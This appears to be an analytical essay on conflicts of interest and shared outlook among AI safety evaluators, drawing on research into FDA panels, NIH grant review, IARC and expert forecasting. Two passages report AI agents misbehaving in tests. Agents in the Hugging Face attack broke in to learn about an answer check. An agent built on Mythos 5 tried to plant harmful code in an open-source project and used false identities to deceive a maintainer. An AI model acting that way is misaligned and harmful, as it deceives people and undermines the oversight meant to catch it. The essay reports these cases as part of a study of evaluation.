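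The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced his appointment as head of AI safety the following month. The scale of the revolt remains uncertain, because the public evidence for the threats is still what unnamed people told a reporter, and nobody is publicly known to have resigned over the appointment.

Christiano worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. He was also a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, but gave up that role when he joined the government.

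The adviser to ControlAI put more weight on a personal connection. Christiano had once shared a house with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the foundation Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy disclosed this in 2017 when it announced a grant to OpenAI, where Christiano and Amodei worked. One reader objected that the arrangement was nine years old and was weak evidence about Christiano's professional judgement. The adviser replied that people who choose to live and work together are more likely to think alike, and noted that Karnofsky later joined Anthropic.

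The adviser is right that such a tie is evidence, but it is weaker evidence than the trusteeship, which was formal and recent. An ordinary conflict-of-interest rule could deal with the trusteeship by making Christiano resign from it and perhaps stay out of decisions about Anthropic. No such rule covers his outlook, which is what the staff reportedly objected to. Kalkar and colleagues argue that, for evaluators in general, disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. To show that Christiano's outlook had captured the institute, a critic would have to find judgements that repeatedly departed from its mandate, but the complaints about his appointment concerned who he was and whom he knew.

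### How funding can shift a field without corrupting anyone

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), the philosophers of science Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner use the history of heart drugs to model how a field's outlook can change even if no researcher's does. In the 1970s and 1980s, many researchers judged drugs for heart patients by whether they suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that irregular beats led to sudden death. Some drugs did this very well, but when a large trial funded by the American government counted deaths instead, patients who took either of two such drugs died more often than those who took a placebo.

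Holman and Bruner used a computer simulation in which scientists learn from their own experiments and from each other's. A simpler version with invented numbers shows how the selection works:

1. Ten laboratories study a drug. Five count irregular heartbeats and five count deaths, and all of them report honestly.
2. The manufacturer notices that the laboratories counting heartbeats get results it likes, and funds only those. It doesn't ask them to change anything.
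3. With the extra money, each funded laboratory publishes twice as much as an unfunded one.
4. Universities hire and promote productive researchers, who train students in their own methods. If publications determine who gets the jobs, the next generation has two researchers counting heartbeats for each one counting deaths.
5. The manufacturer goes on funding the same method, so the ratio becomes four to one and then eight to one.

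If a share *p* of researchers use the favoured method, and funding makes each of them *k* times as productive as the others, their share in the next generation is *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*). With *k* = 2, the share rises from one half to two thirds, then four fifths, then eight ninths. This happens because productive scientists get the appointments. Nobody has to take a bribe or change their mind, so a search for dishonest individuals would find none. The researchers who count deaths may also come to trust the drug, because most of the studies they read are favourable.

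The mechanism could also work through philanthropy, because it doesn't require a profit motive. It needs researchers with different methods, a funder that can tell which researchers it prefers, and a career system that rewards the work that funding makes possible. A foundation worried about extinction will understandably support people who study it. Ahmed and colleagues observed career advice and prize competitions in AI safety, and these could strengthen the effect by selecting people before they apply for a grant.

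Philanthropy differs from the drug case because the manufacturer wanted a particular answer, whereas a foundation that pays for tests of whether AI agents resist human control may be delighted if they don't. Its money is therefore more likely to limit which questions researchers study than to bias their answers, at least while they can publish reassuring results without losing their grants. That would produce the gap in coverage that Kalkar and colleagues complain of, even if every test were sound.

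Independence during a grant doesn't rule out this kind of selection. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as a resource that the evaluator controls, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, and they rate computing credits from a company lower. This is a sensible way to judge a single project, but the donor decides whom to fund before the project starts, and may choose an evaluator for the methods she already uses even if the grant leaves her completely free to use others.

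Developers could also select evaluators without paying them, by giving more access to those whose methods they like. METR's refusal of company fees would not prevent this. It is unknown how strong either effect has been in AI safety, because the critics document who funded whom but not how evaluators' methods changed afterwards. Having several funders with different interests would weaken the effect of funding, and the field has government money and university researchers as well as foundations.

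### Have the ties changed any findings?

One defence of today's evaluators is that skilled people are scarce. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Scarcity explains these ties, but they can still do harm. The argument also applies mainly to tests of the most advanced systems. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, pointed out that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can evaluate AI too.

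A reader of the ControlAI adviser's essay thought it fairer to criticise evaluators for their decisions than for who they know, and noted that financial regulators also recruit from the industry they supervise. But Kwak tried to explain why those same regulators deferred to banks, so the comparison is a weak defence. Still, the reader is right that a tie doesn't prove bias. Tom Cunningham joined METR soon after leaving OpenAI, and Bak-Coleman lists him among the conflicts of interest that METR's checklist missed. But Cunningham complained when he left that his team was becoming a propaganda arm, so his former job could as easily have made him too harsh on OpenAI as too kind.

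Evaluators also publish findings that embarrass developers. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report in May 2026. Three months later, METR's investigators and their Redwood colleague studied about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), they found that the agents had broken in to learn about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran. Some evaluators also depend less than others on developers' goodwill. In a discussion of *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a commenter writing for Redwood said that losing official relations with developers would disappoint Redwood but not threaten its existence.

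During tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and invented false identities to win a maintainer's approval. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) reported that the institute published this and began planning an independent review with METR. But METR receives some of its funding from the institute. METR may well do the review properly, but a reviewer with no ties to either organisation would be easier to trust.

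This record is strong evidence that evaluators don't simply protect developers. There is also some evidence that they don't exaggerate the dangers that interest them most. Alex Mallen of Redwood, which specialises in the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Members of the community also disagree with each other, as the dispute over extinction shows, and forecasters who study AI disagree widely about the size of the risk.

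None of this answers the complaint about coverage, however. METR, Redwood and the British institute were harsh about agents that escape control or attack computers, subjects this community already considers important. The six biologists on the hypothetical panel could have criticised every developer and often argued with each other without testing for wrong medical doses.

The evidence on coverage is mixed. Transluce, whose head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, published a report on how AI models behave in conversations about mental health, which can cause everyday harms. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly than developers did. So outsiders do test for everyday harms, but many work in universities and non-profits without early access to new models. Adan and colleagues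 cite the same study's finding that people from poorer countries are underrepresented among evaluators.

A narrow focus is also not always a sign of capture. METR is a private organisation that chose its own speciality, and keeping to it does not amount to capture. An auditor who tests only for catastrophic risks under the Illinois law is doing what legislators asked. To guard against ideological capture, Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers rather than evaluators to decide which risks need checking, but in Illinois this arrangement produced the narrow focus they dislike. The charge of capture is stronger against a body that has a broad public mandate but repeatedly examines only the part that one community cares about.

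The social and financial ties are therefore well established, and it is plausible, and partly documented, that evaluators choose questions in a skewed way. There is much less evidence that a shared outlook has made individual findings wrong. METR's admission that its relations with companies affected its drafting is the closest to direct evidence, but it concerns dependence on developers more than a common ideology. A better test would give one team from inside the community and one from outside it the same model, budget and deadline, then compare what each team chose to look for and what it found. Neither the critics nor the defenders cite such a comparison.

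## Do members' ties and expertise change what a panel decides?

No one has tested this on AI evaluators, but researchers can study decades of votes by expert committees in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks outside experts whether it should approve new drugs. Committee members declare their financial ties before a meeting and vote on the record, so researchers can check whether people with ties vote differently. The FDA can ignore the advice but often follows it. It declined to approve 67% of the drugs that committees voted against, according to research described in AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*.

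### Would panels decide differently without their tied members?

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, read the transcripts of 221 FDA drug committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings at least one voter declared a financial conflict, most often consulting work or an investment. Members stepped aside because of a conflict only about 1% of the time. Seventy-six meetings included a suitable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. When the researchers recounted these votes without the members who had conflicts, the result was not reversed at any meeting.

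Deleting the votes of members with ties made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight, and left it unchanged at four. Much of the drop may reflect there being fewer votes to count rather than bias. If twelve members all vote for a drug and three of them have ties, deleting those three votes cuts the margin from twelve to nine, even though the three voted as their colleagues did. Up to half of the votes in this part of the study were unanimously in favour.

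A better test is to compare people who sat through the same meeting. Lurie and colleagues could do this for 23 meetings where the vote was split and at least one member had a conflict. Members with any tie were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as members without one (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). Members with ties to a competitor of the sponsor (the company seeking approval) were 1.20 times as likely. They found no effect for ties to the sponsor, but they had only eleven meetings to examine.

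Members paid by a rival favoured the drug, which is odd because the rival would presumably want it to fail. Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have screened out the worst sponsor ties beforehand, and that a tie of any kind may just be a sign that someone is well disposed towards industry. If the second explanation is right, the money partly reflects the shared outlook that Kwak described among bank regulators, and a member who gave up her consulting fees might keep voting the same way.

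The recount also can't remove the influence of what members with ties said in the discussion. Lurie and colleagues checked for this influence by testing whether panels with more such members voted more favourably overall. They found no such pattern, but the drugs differed so much between meetings that a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

Members with financial ties can still decide a close vote. In February 2005, just after the period of the study, an FDA panel considered the safety of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from any of the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the votes of members with ties, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. But excluding such members can leave a panel without the expertise it needs.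 Another panel that year discussed whether a diabetes drug harmed the heart, and no cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict.

### Ties to one company and ties to several

Eleven meetings were too few to settle whether sponsor ties matter. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covers 379 meetings, with 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Pham-Kanter distinguished members with a financial interest only in the sponsor from those with interests in both the sponsor and its competitors.

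Members tied only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor, compared with members who had no ties. For members tied to both sides, the ratio was 1.16, a difference that chance could easily explain. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, it was 4.97. If an untied member has a 50% chance of voting yes, a ratio of 1.49 means a chance of about 60%, and a ratio of 4.97 means about 83%. Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Kanter, gave similar figures at the conference that AJMC covered. A tie to the sponsor in general added about ten percentage points, while a seat on its advisory board or an ownership stake raised the chance from 50% to 85%.

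*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (Milbank Quarterly, 2014) also found that members who owned part of the sponsor, or gave paid talks for it alone, were more likely to vote in its favour. Members who took honoraria from both the sponsor and its rivals were less likely to do so than members with no ties.

An exclusive tie might matter more because someone who works for five companies can risk annoying one of them, and because rivals' interests conflict. But a sponsor will tend to fill its advisory board with scientists who already think well of its drug and might have voted for it anyway. Pham-Kanter observed ties rather than assigning them at random, so her results can't separate these explanations. The advisory-board figure is much harder to dismiss, but the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 is modest, and a significant result beside a non-significant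 one doesn't prove that the two groups differ.

Other studies are less clear. The research firm ERG extended Lurie's data to 2008 at the FDA's request and, by The Milbank Quarterly's account, found no statistically significant relationship. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found that members with ties had a weak tendency to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but were significantly less likely to do so under a broader definition. Members' votes were more strongly related to their level of expertise than to their ties. *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members with and without Financial Conflict* reports on a Japanese gout guideline panel. On at least one question, the eight members with ties were, if anything, less favorable to drug treatment than the eighteen without, though eight people are too few to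 prove much.

The disagreement makes sense if "a financial tie" covers several different things. A grant to a hospital, a well-paid seat on the sponsor's advisory board and a lecture fee from a competitor give a panel member different incentives when voting. A register that records only whether someone has a conflict therefore omits the most useful detail, which is the type of tie.

Industry influence can reach a panel through members who seem independent. FDA committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, checked 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11% of meetings, the group had taken money from the sponsor of the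 drug under review. The representatives often did not disclose these ties at the meeting. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties affected votes.

### Reviewers who know more and favour their own field

Cooper and Golec's finding about expertise raises the possibility that the people with ties may also be the people who know most, so a rule that removes bias may also remove knowledge. The economist Danielle Li measured both bias and knowledge at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists score biomedical grant applications. These scientists favour or oppose an application mostly for intellectual reasons, so the study is more relevant to capture by an expert group than by companies.

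In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li concluded that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about work in their own area. Her 2013 working draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, explains how she separated expertise from bias. She linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them, and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

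Good scientists get more citations, so reviewers could have cited an applicant's work just because it was good. To separate closeness from quality, Li used the difference between the committees' permanent members, who served four-year terms and carried more weight, and their temporary members, who had similar qualifications. She compared applicants at the same meeting whose work had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent ones. To measure the quality of rejected applications, she matched application titles to later papers and counted the papers' citations. She could do this because applicants for these large grants have often nearly finished the research already and publish it even if they are rejected.

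Bias and expertise should show up differently in such data. A biased reviewer helps every applicant in his field, while a well-informed one helps the strong applicants and hurts the weak ones, because he can tell them apart. Li found both patterns. In the draft, each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised her chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a considerable improvement in the application would have. But committees were also better at picking out good work when a permanent member knew the area. If they had treated applicants close to permanent members like strangers, the quality of the research they funded would have fallen by 2% to 3%. In the published paper, Li cautiously concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

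Li's theoretical model also shows when a biased adviser stops being useful. Suppose a committee wants to fund only applications worth at least 70 points, and a reviewer gets a private benefit worth five points whenever it funds one in his own field. He will recommend any application in his field that he believes is worth more than 65. The committee can still follow his advice, because the applications he recommends are worth more than 70 on average. If his private benefit were 40 points, he would recommend almost everything in his field, the average would drop below 70, and a sensible committee would ignore him, however much he knew.

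The measured gain in quality is small, and it leaves out some harms. Li measured quality by publications and citations, which partly reflect what people in an established field already admire. She has also said that bias can do harm before anyone applies. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, Love quotes her asking whether a researcher who expects a hostile committee will bother to put effort into the work. The American Economic Association's account of the paper makes a similar point about students who stay out of a field that looks like a club. The data on 100,000 applications leave out people who were discouraged from applying.

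Reviewers don't always favour their own field either. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own work. One possible explanation is that the NIH reviewers favoured people and groups they recognised, and that when names are hidden, the only remaining effect of expertise is that specialists notice more faults. Evaluators of AI systems usually can't work blind, because they know whose model they are testing.

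### When is a biased expert worth having?

The trade-off depends on how many people sit on the panel, as an example with invented numbers shows. A panel has to estimate how dangerous a model is on some numerical scale, and it takes the average of its members' estimates. The ministry that appoints it can choose between two kinds of member:

- Experts with ties to the developer, whose individual errors have a variance of 1, meaning that their estimates scatter fairly little. On average they also underestimate the danger by 0.5.
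- Untied members who know less. Their errors have a variance of 2, but they have no tendency to guess too high or too low.

Mean squared error, a standard measure of accuracy, is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. It equals the variance plus the square of the bias. When *n* people average their estimates, their individual errors partly cancel and the variance shrinks to 1/*n* of its size, but any bias they all share remains. The tied panel therefore has an error of 1/*n* + 0.25, and the untied panel's is 2/*n*.

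| Members | Tied experts | Untied members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.313 | 0.125 |

A ministry that can appoint only one person should choose the tied expert. With four members the two panels are equally accurate, and with more than four the untied panel is better, because its error keeps falling towards zero as members are added, while the tied panel's error never falls below 0.25. The panels are equally accurate when the number of members equals the difference between the variances divided by the square of the bias, so the result is very sensitive to the bias. If the tied experts underestimated the danger by only 0.25, the untied panel would need more than 16 members to be more accurate.

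The ministry could also appoint two tied and two untied members. Their combined error would be about 0.44, lower than that of four members of either kind, because the tied members add precision and the untied members halve the bias.

The example assumes that the tied members lean the same way by the same amount, which is reasonable if they all own shares in one developer but less so if they work for rivals. It also assumes that members' individual errors are independent. Untied members who all trained in the same place may make the same errors, and adding more of them then helps much less. Finally, it assumes that members form their estimates separately, though on real panels they often don't.

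### Who votes first

At an FDA meeting in March 1999, the chairman asked whether there was enough evidence to approve Vioxx as a painkiller. He turned first to a Dr Katona, who replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." At the time, members voted aloud in seating order. In 2007 the FDA switched to electronic voting, in which members all vote at once and then explain their votes.

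Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change to find out how often members had followed those who voted before them. They collected 10,466 votes cast on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Members voted unanimously on 48% of questions under the old system and 29% under the new one. Because the questions might have become harder, Newham and Midjord also built a statistical model of how members decide. In the model, each member forms a private opinion, which is wrong about 20% of the time. Some members vote on that opinion alone, while others also consider the votes they have already heard.

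Newham and Midjord estimated that about half of the members were willing to be swayed by their colleagues' votes, and that about 9% of all sequential votes were herd votes. A herd vote is one that the member would have cast the other way without hearing the others, such as a yes from someone with mild doubts after four colleagues have said yes. Herd votes make a panel look much more certain than it is. In simulations of panels that began with no leaning either way, 25% of panels that voted sequentially were unanimous, against 9% of those that voted simultaneously. Simultaneous voting also led to the correct answer more often, especially when each member's information was poor.

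Temporary members were easier to sway than regular ones (55% against 38%). Patient representatives were the hardest to sway, though they had less precise information. Inviting one outsider for a day may therefore not be enough to break up a closed group, because a newcomer may be the person most likely to go along with the committee.

Voting in turn may also have hidden some of the effect of financial ties. In one of Newham and Midjord's analyses, members with a conflict waiver (permission to take part despite a conflict) were about eight percentage points more likely than others to vote yes when everybody voted at once. When members voted in turn, there was practically no difference. The result is statistically weak, significant only at the 10% level. But all of Lurie's meetings used the old system of voting in turn, in which an untied member could follow a tied one, and comparing their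 votes would then show no bias.

Members can influence each other during the discussion even if they vote simultaneously. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration* examined split votes on an FDA panel for heart devices and found that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everybody voted at the same time. The reason is unclear, since simple herding would predict the opposite, but the seating plan evidently mattered. In experiments with 369 evaluators of research proposals, *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* found that people lowered their scores after seeing a colleague's criticism more readily than they raised them after seeing praise. If a panel circulates scores early, they may therefore move towards the harshest member's. Members can avoid much of this influence by writing down their own judgements before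 they hear anyone else's.

### Invited specialists at the cancer agency

A panel can also draw on the knowledge of experts with ties to interested parties while keeping them out of the decision. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, does this when it judges whether a substance or occupation can cause cancer. A working group of scientists reviews the studies, drafts the text and votes on the classification. IARC publishes the results as monographs, which regulators and courts often rely on.

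IARC lets scientists who have essential knowledge but also a conflict of interest attend as "invited specialists", who may present data, answer questions and join the discussion. Under IARC's *Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2018), they may not chair the meeting or any subgroup, or draft text that describes or interprets the cancer data. They also have no part in the final evaluation and no vote. Observers are more restricted still and may speak only when the chair invites them. At the 2018 meeting on IARC's own rules, one observer worked for a consulting firm that the American Beverage Association had paid to prepare comments. IARC printed this beside her name in the list of participants.

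In terms of the worked example, the invited specialist should in principle reduce the other members' variance without adding her own bias to the average. But a toxicologist who explains why a rat study is unreliable is also arguing for a conclusion, and the working group may not know enough to separate the knowledge from the argument. The ban on drafting helps, because somebody without a conflict has to understand the argument well enough to write it down. NICE, the body that judges whether medicines are worth their cost to Britain's health service, similarly hears clinical specialists as expert witnesses. But *The Political Sociology of NICE* criticises it for going further in 2009, when it let companies attend the meetings about their own products.

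IARC's rule mainly targets financial interests. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which generally sides with business, accuses the agency of failing to police ideological, professional and publishing conflicts, and says this has tainted its work on the weedkiller glyphosate. The foundation has an obvious interest in the matter, so its charge isn't proof. But the rule does leave a gap, because a scientist who has built a career on showing that a chemical is dangerous can hold a full seat and draft the chapter on it, while one who has consulted for its manufacturer can't.

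The foundation also complains that IARC keeps its deliberations and voting records secret. This makes the arrangement hard to assess, because outsiders can't repeat Lurie's recount. IARC's own advisers said in the *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) that the process should be fully transparent and that members' conflicts should be "fully revealed and addressed". Lurie, testifying to the FDA for the consumer group CSPI (2024), argued that the agency's committees should keep voting. Others think votes can limit a regulator's options. Sean Tunis, a former Medicare official, told the AJMC conference that experts on Medicare's committee voiced doubts in private but almost never in public, until the committee replaced yes-or-no questions with a rating scale. Published ratings might suit AI panels too, since few questions about a model's risks have a yes-or-no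 answer.

### How much of this applies to AI?

Former employees of AI developers often own shares in a single company, and Pham-Kanter found some of her strongest effects among people with a stake in the sponsor alone. Financial ties may well be a worse problem in AI than in medicine. At the time of Lurie's study, the FDA automatically excluded anyone who had more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their wealth, invested in an affected company. An early employee of OpenAI or Anthropic could easily own far more than that. The drug studies are therefore weak evidence of how a person votes when most of her savings depend on the result, and the effect may keep growing above the FDA's limit.

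Her more reassuring result, that ties to several companies roughly cancel out, applies only to some AI decisions. Competitors' interests conflict over whether one company's model is safe enough to release, but are much the same on whether auditors need access to training data or whether a whole class of systems is too dangerous to build. On those shared questions, the biases from owning shares in four developers would add up. The COX-2 meeting fits this concern. It judged similar drugs from several companies together, and members paid by any of the makers were far more favourable than their colleagues.

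The NIH reviewers in Li's study were biased because they knew and liked a field, and the knowledge came with the liking. Her results are a reason not to exclude an expert on biological weapons from a panel because she thinks biological weapons are important. They don't support letting shareholders vote, because an engineer's understanding of how a model works doesn't depend on owning part of the company. She could sell her shares without losing that understanding, or advise without voting if the company's rules prevent a sale.

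Nobody can yet apply Li's method to AI evaluation. She could check reviewers' judgments against later citations, but there is no comparable record of which warnings about AI models were right, partly because developers fix the weaknesses that evaluators find. So no one knows how much more accurate the insiders are, and the crossover at four members in the worked example can't serve as a rule for real panels.

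Panel size matters in AI evaluation too. A typical FDA meeting in Lurie's study had about nine committee members and four voting consultants, which is one reason excluding those with ties never reversed a result. Three people investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR and Redwood. In a team that small, one person's leaning can decide the outcome. Such teams usually write a report instead of voting, and whoever drafts the summary has more influence than one vote in thirteen would give them. IARC's ban on drafting is therefore probably more useful to AI evaluators than its ban on voting.

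An AI panel could copy the arrangement closely. Developers' engineers would explain the system, answer written questions and correct factual errors, then leave the panel to discuss its conclusions without them. Because a developer's comments can also change a report's tone, as they did in METR's Hugging Face investigation, the panel could ask for comments on the factual sections only and publish them with its replies.

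Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a broadly similar recommendation in *Frontier AI Auditing*, that companies should have a structured chance to correct factual errors without undue influence on the conclusions. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and suggest that several organisations form a consortium where one lacks the necessary expertise. They also propose a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. This would weaken old loyalties but would not address any shares those people still own, and while the field is so small, it would also keep some of the best-informed people away from the work for a time.

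## Does mixing disciplines weaken the hold of any one group?

An evaluator who sells her shares in a developer still looks for the risks she was trained to look for. The usual remedy for a shared outlook is to appoint people from several disciplines. The mathematical case for doing so starts with a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group settles a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and each member has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. If the members' errors are independent, the group's chance of being right rises with its size and approaches certainty. When each member is right 60% of the time, a panel of three is right 65% of the time, a panel of 15 is right 79% and a panel of 101 is right 98%. If each member is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse, so the best panel is one person.

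Errors are independent if knowing that one member made a mistake doesn't help you predict whether another did. Evaluators who all rely on the same test don't make independent errors. Suppose a model hides a dangerous ability from the standard test. Each evaluator is then more likely to be wrong than right about that model, so adding evaluators makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Across many models the same evaluators may usually be right, but their errors will cluster on the few models on which the test fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that independence and competence are in fundamental tension, and challenge the idea that huge groups are infallible. Their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also titled *Jury Theorems*, mentions rival theorems in which a small group does best, or a very large one can still be wrong.

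### How many independent judges does a panel have?

A standard formula shows how much a panel loses when its members' errors are correlated. Suppose *n* people each estimate how dangerous a model is. Their errors all have the same variance, and any two members' errors have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their average is the individual variance multiplied by (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. If *m* independent people made the estimates, it would be the individual variance divided by *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

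*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Fifteen members of one field whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 15/8, or about 1.9, independent judges. Appointing more people from the same field hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed 1/0.5, or two.

Now suppose the 15 members come from three fields, five from each, with a correlation of 0.5 inside a field and 0.1 between fields. Each member has four colleagues from her own field and ten from the others, so (*n* − 1)*r* becomes 4 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.1, which is 3. The panel counts as 15/4, or 3.75 independent judges. The same correlations give these results for other panels:

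| Panel | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|
| 15 members of one field | 1.9 |
| 2 members from different fields | 1.8 |
| 3 members from different fields | 2.5 |
| 15 members, five from each of three fields | 3.75 |
| 14 members, two from each of seven fields | 5.2 |
| 15 members from different fields | 6.25 |

Two people from different fields are almost as good as 15 from one. But these correlations are invented, and the advantage of mixing depends on them. If the correlation within a field were only 0.2, the one-field panel would be equivalent to 3.9 independent judges and the three-field panel to 5.4.

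The formula covers only random errors. Mixing disciplines does not remove a bias that all members share. With the figures from the earlier example of experts tied to a developer (an individual variance of 1 and a bias of 0.5), the mean squared error is about 0.78 for the one-field panel and 0.52 for the three-field panel, and the bias accounts for 0.25 of each. Biologists, economists and lawyers who all rely on one developer's summary of its own tests will share any bias in that summary. Mixing disciplines therefore protects better against capture by an expert group than against capture by a developer.

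A panel can also average its estimates perfectly and still answer too narrow a question. In the invented example, only the pharmacist on the ministry panel thought to ask about wrong medical doses. One member can fill a gap like that, but only if her colleagues act on what she says.

### Deference on funding panels

In *How Professors Think* (2009), the sociologist Michèle Lamont examined how experts from different disciplines judge research together. Her evidence came from 12 panels in five American competitions for research funding in the humanities and social sciences. *How Quality Is Recognized by Peer Review Panels* (Lamont and Guetzkow, 2016) reports that she drew on 81 interviews with panel members and the officials running the competitions, and observed three panels.

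*Beyond blind faith* (Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow, 2006) describes the panels' unwritten rules. Members deferred to whoever knew the subject, treated each discipline as the authority on proposals from its own field, and judged each proposal by the standards of the applicant's discipline. An anthropologist who felt unable to judge philosophy proposals always deferred to members with some expertise in philosophy. A historian wanted to dispute a colleague's low opinion of a proposal about Russia, but gave way when the colleague said there were already eleven books on the subject in Russian. Breaking these rules was the most common cause of conflict, and Lamont and colleagues conclude that the panels were not a forum for challenging other disciplines or their methods.

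Deference can cancel the advantage of mixing. If ten members of the three-field panel defer to its five biologists about biological weapons, the panel's view on that subject is the view of five biologists. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 1.7 independent judges, slightly fewer than if all 15 members had been biologists. If the panel had only one biologist, the number would be one. Mixing disciplines in this way divides authority among the fields, but nobody challenges a field on its own subject.

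Members did not necessarily use this authority to favour their own field. Most thought panellists were hardest on proposals from their own discipline, because they could see the weaknesses. One panel chair said the more Middle East specialists he had, the fewer Middle East proposals got through. Members who pushed their own field also lost credibility with the others. Li, by contrast, found that reviewers at the National Institutes of Health favoured work close to their own. Her evidence on this point is stronger because she measured funding decisions, whereas Lamont's interviewees were describing their own conduct. But the presence of other disciplines may also have restrained Lamont's panellists.

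That restraint was easier for people in some fields than in others. One historian called it a luxury, since history won many awards. Philosophy won few, and colleagues described two philosophers as very eager to see it among the winners. Specialists in a neglected AI risk might behave more like the philosophers.

Panellists who didn't know enough to judge a proposal sometimes relied on taste. One, a keen follower of dance, particularly liked a proposal on dance. Lamont wrote in HuffPost's *A Fairness Doctrine For Academia* that panellists had no agreed standards for interdisciplinary work and fell back on those of existing disciplines. Evaluators could do the same with a new kind of AI harm that doesn't belong to any established field.

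Lamont and Katri Huutoniemi later compared these panels with four at the Academy of Finland, which funds research. Lamont and Guetzkow report that members deferred less when their expertise overlapped, because it was harder for any one specialist to have the last word. Members also seemed to trade votes less when they rated each proposal separately instead of ranking them, and when the panel gave advice instead of making the decision. The comparison was exploratory, and the panels also differed in country and subject, so it can't show which difference mattered. A funding panel can also avoid conflict by giving every field some awards, which an AI panel can't do when it has to say whether one model is dangerous.

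### Specialists and forecasters on extinction

Experts who argue with each other may still not change anyone's mind. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 89 subject experts. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the rules rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

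The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither group materially changed the other's views. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a secondary source, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

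The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them examine why. In its 2024 report, the worried group, all subject experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups were chosen for their disagreement, so the gap doesn't measure how far apart experts and forecasters are in general. According to a summary of Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), neither group changed its position much after seeing new information and opposing arguments. They still disagreed mostly about the distant future and who should bear the burden of proof, which ControlAI's adviser also disputes with evaluators.

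A ministry also can't easily decide which group to believe by checking past forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions with known answers by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Longterm Wiki reports that, for a set of advances that did happen, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. The experts were less wrong about the speed of AI progress, but this doesn't show that they are right about extinction.

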